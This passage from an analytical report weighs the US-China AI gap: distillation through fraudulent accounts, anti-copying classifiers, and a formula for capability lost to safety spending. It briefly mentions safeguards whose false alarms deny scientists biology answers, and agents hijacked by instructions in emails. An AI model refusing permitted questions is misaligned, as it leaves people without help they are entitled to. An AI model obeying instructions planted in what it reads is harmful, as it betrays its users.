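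The House committees conclude that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities extracted from American models, citing federal investigations that found major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. The security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai didn't respond to Axios.

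Distillation may also explain why some models are strong in one field and weak in another. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers it as a possible reason for K3's poor results on exploit-building in the British and American tests. A distilled model learns mostly from what the leading model outputs, and a well-guarded model outputs little about writing exploits.

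Sources disagree about how much distillation matters. An American official told Reuters in November 2026 that the US government saw it as the main reason Chinese models had caught up, while people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Heavy reliance on distillation would help explain why the gap is small and why it lasts. A follower can't copy a model before it is available, so if collecting answers takes one month and training on them takes three, the follower will be at least four months behind on whatever it copies. It can catch up after each release, but it needs abilities of its own to take the lead.

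Safeguards directly affect distillation. If Claude Fable 5's classifiers against copying slowed it by two months, they would protect Anthropic's lead more than any refusal to discuss viruses does. But these classifiers protect a company's investment, so a developer would have reason to pay for them even without safety rules.

### If safety spending were zero

A simple calculation gives a sense of how much safety spending costs closed developers in capability. Suppose a developer uses a share s of its computing for safety and moves all of it to improving its models. If its computing power doubles every nine months, as worldwide additions of new capacity have, the extra computing puts it ahead of schedule by:

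months gained = 9 × log₂(1 ÷ (1 − s))

If safety takes a 5% share, dropping it gains a developer about 0.7 months, or 20 days. At 16%, the highest share that OpenAI reported for its Safety Reasoner in some launches, the gain is about 2.3 months. Running modern classifiers takes a far smaller share than either. Open-weight developers spend less on safety and would gain less from dropping it, so the closed developers' lead in ability would be slightly larger if neither group spent anything on safety.

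Absolute sums can be misleading. If Anthropic spent 5% of its $895 billion in commitments on safety, that would be about $45 billion, over 400 times Z.ai's 2025 revenue. Z.ai couldn't match that sum or the other $850 billion, so the safety spending would be a separate barrier only if a rule required rivals to match it.

Dropping safeguards would also win back some of the customers that closed developers lost to false alarms. Hugging Face could have used a closed model for its investigation, and scientists would no longer be denied answers about biology. But closed developers would lose other customers if they also stopped training agents to resist hijacking, since a bank would not want an agent that follows instructions in any email it reads.

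The government's response could matter more than either effect. If one gap in Fable 5's safeguards was enough for a suspension, a closed frontier model with no safeguards might never have reached the market. A closed developer under that kind of scrutiny spends on safety partly so that it is allowed to sell its model.

Together, these effects would probably not put an open-weight developer ahead of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google in ability, but they could change the order among those three. The three companies have similar resources and often overtake one another, so a reputation for agents that are hard to hijack, or an 18-day suspension, could decide which of them wins a large customer.
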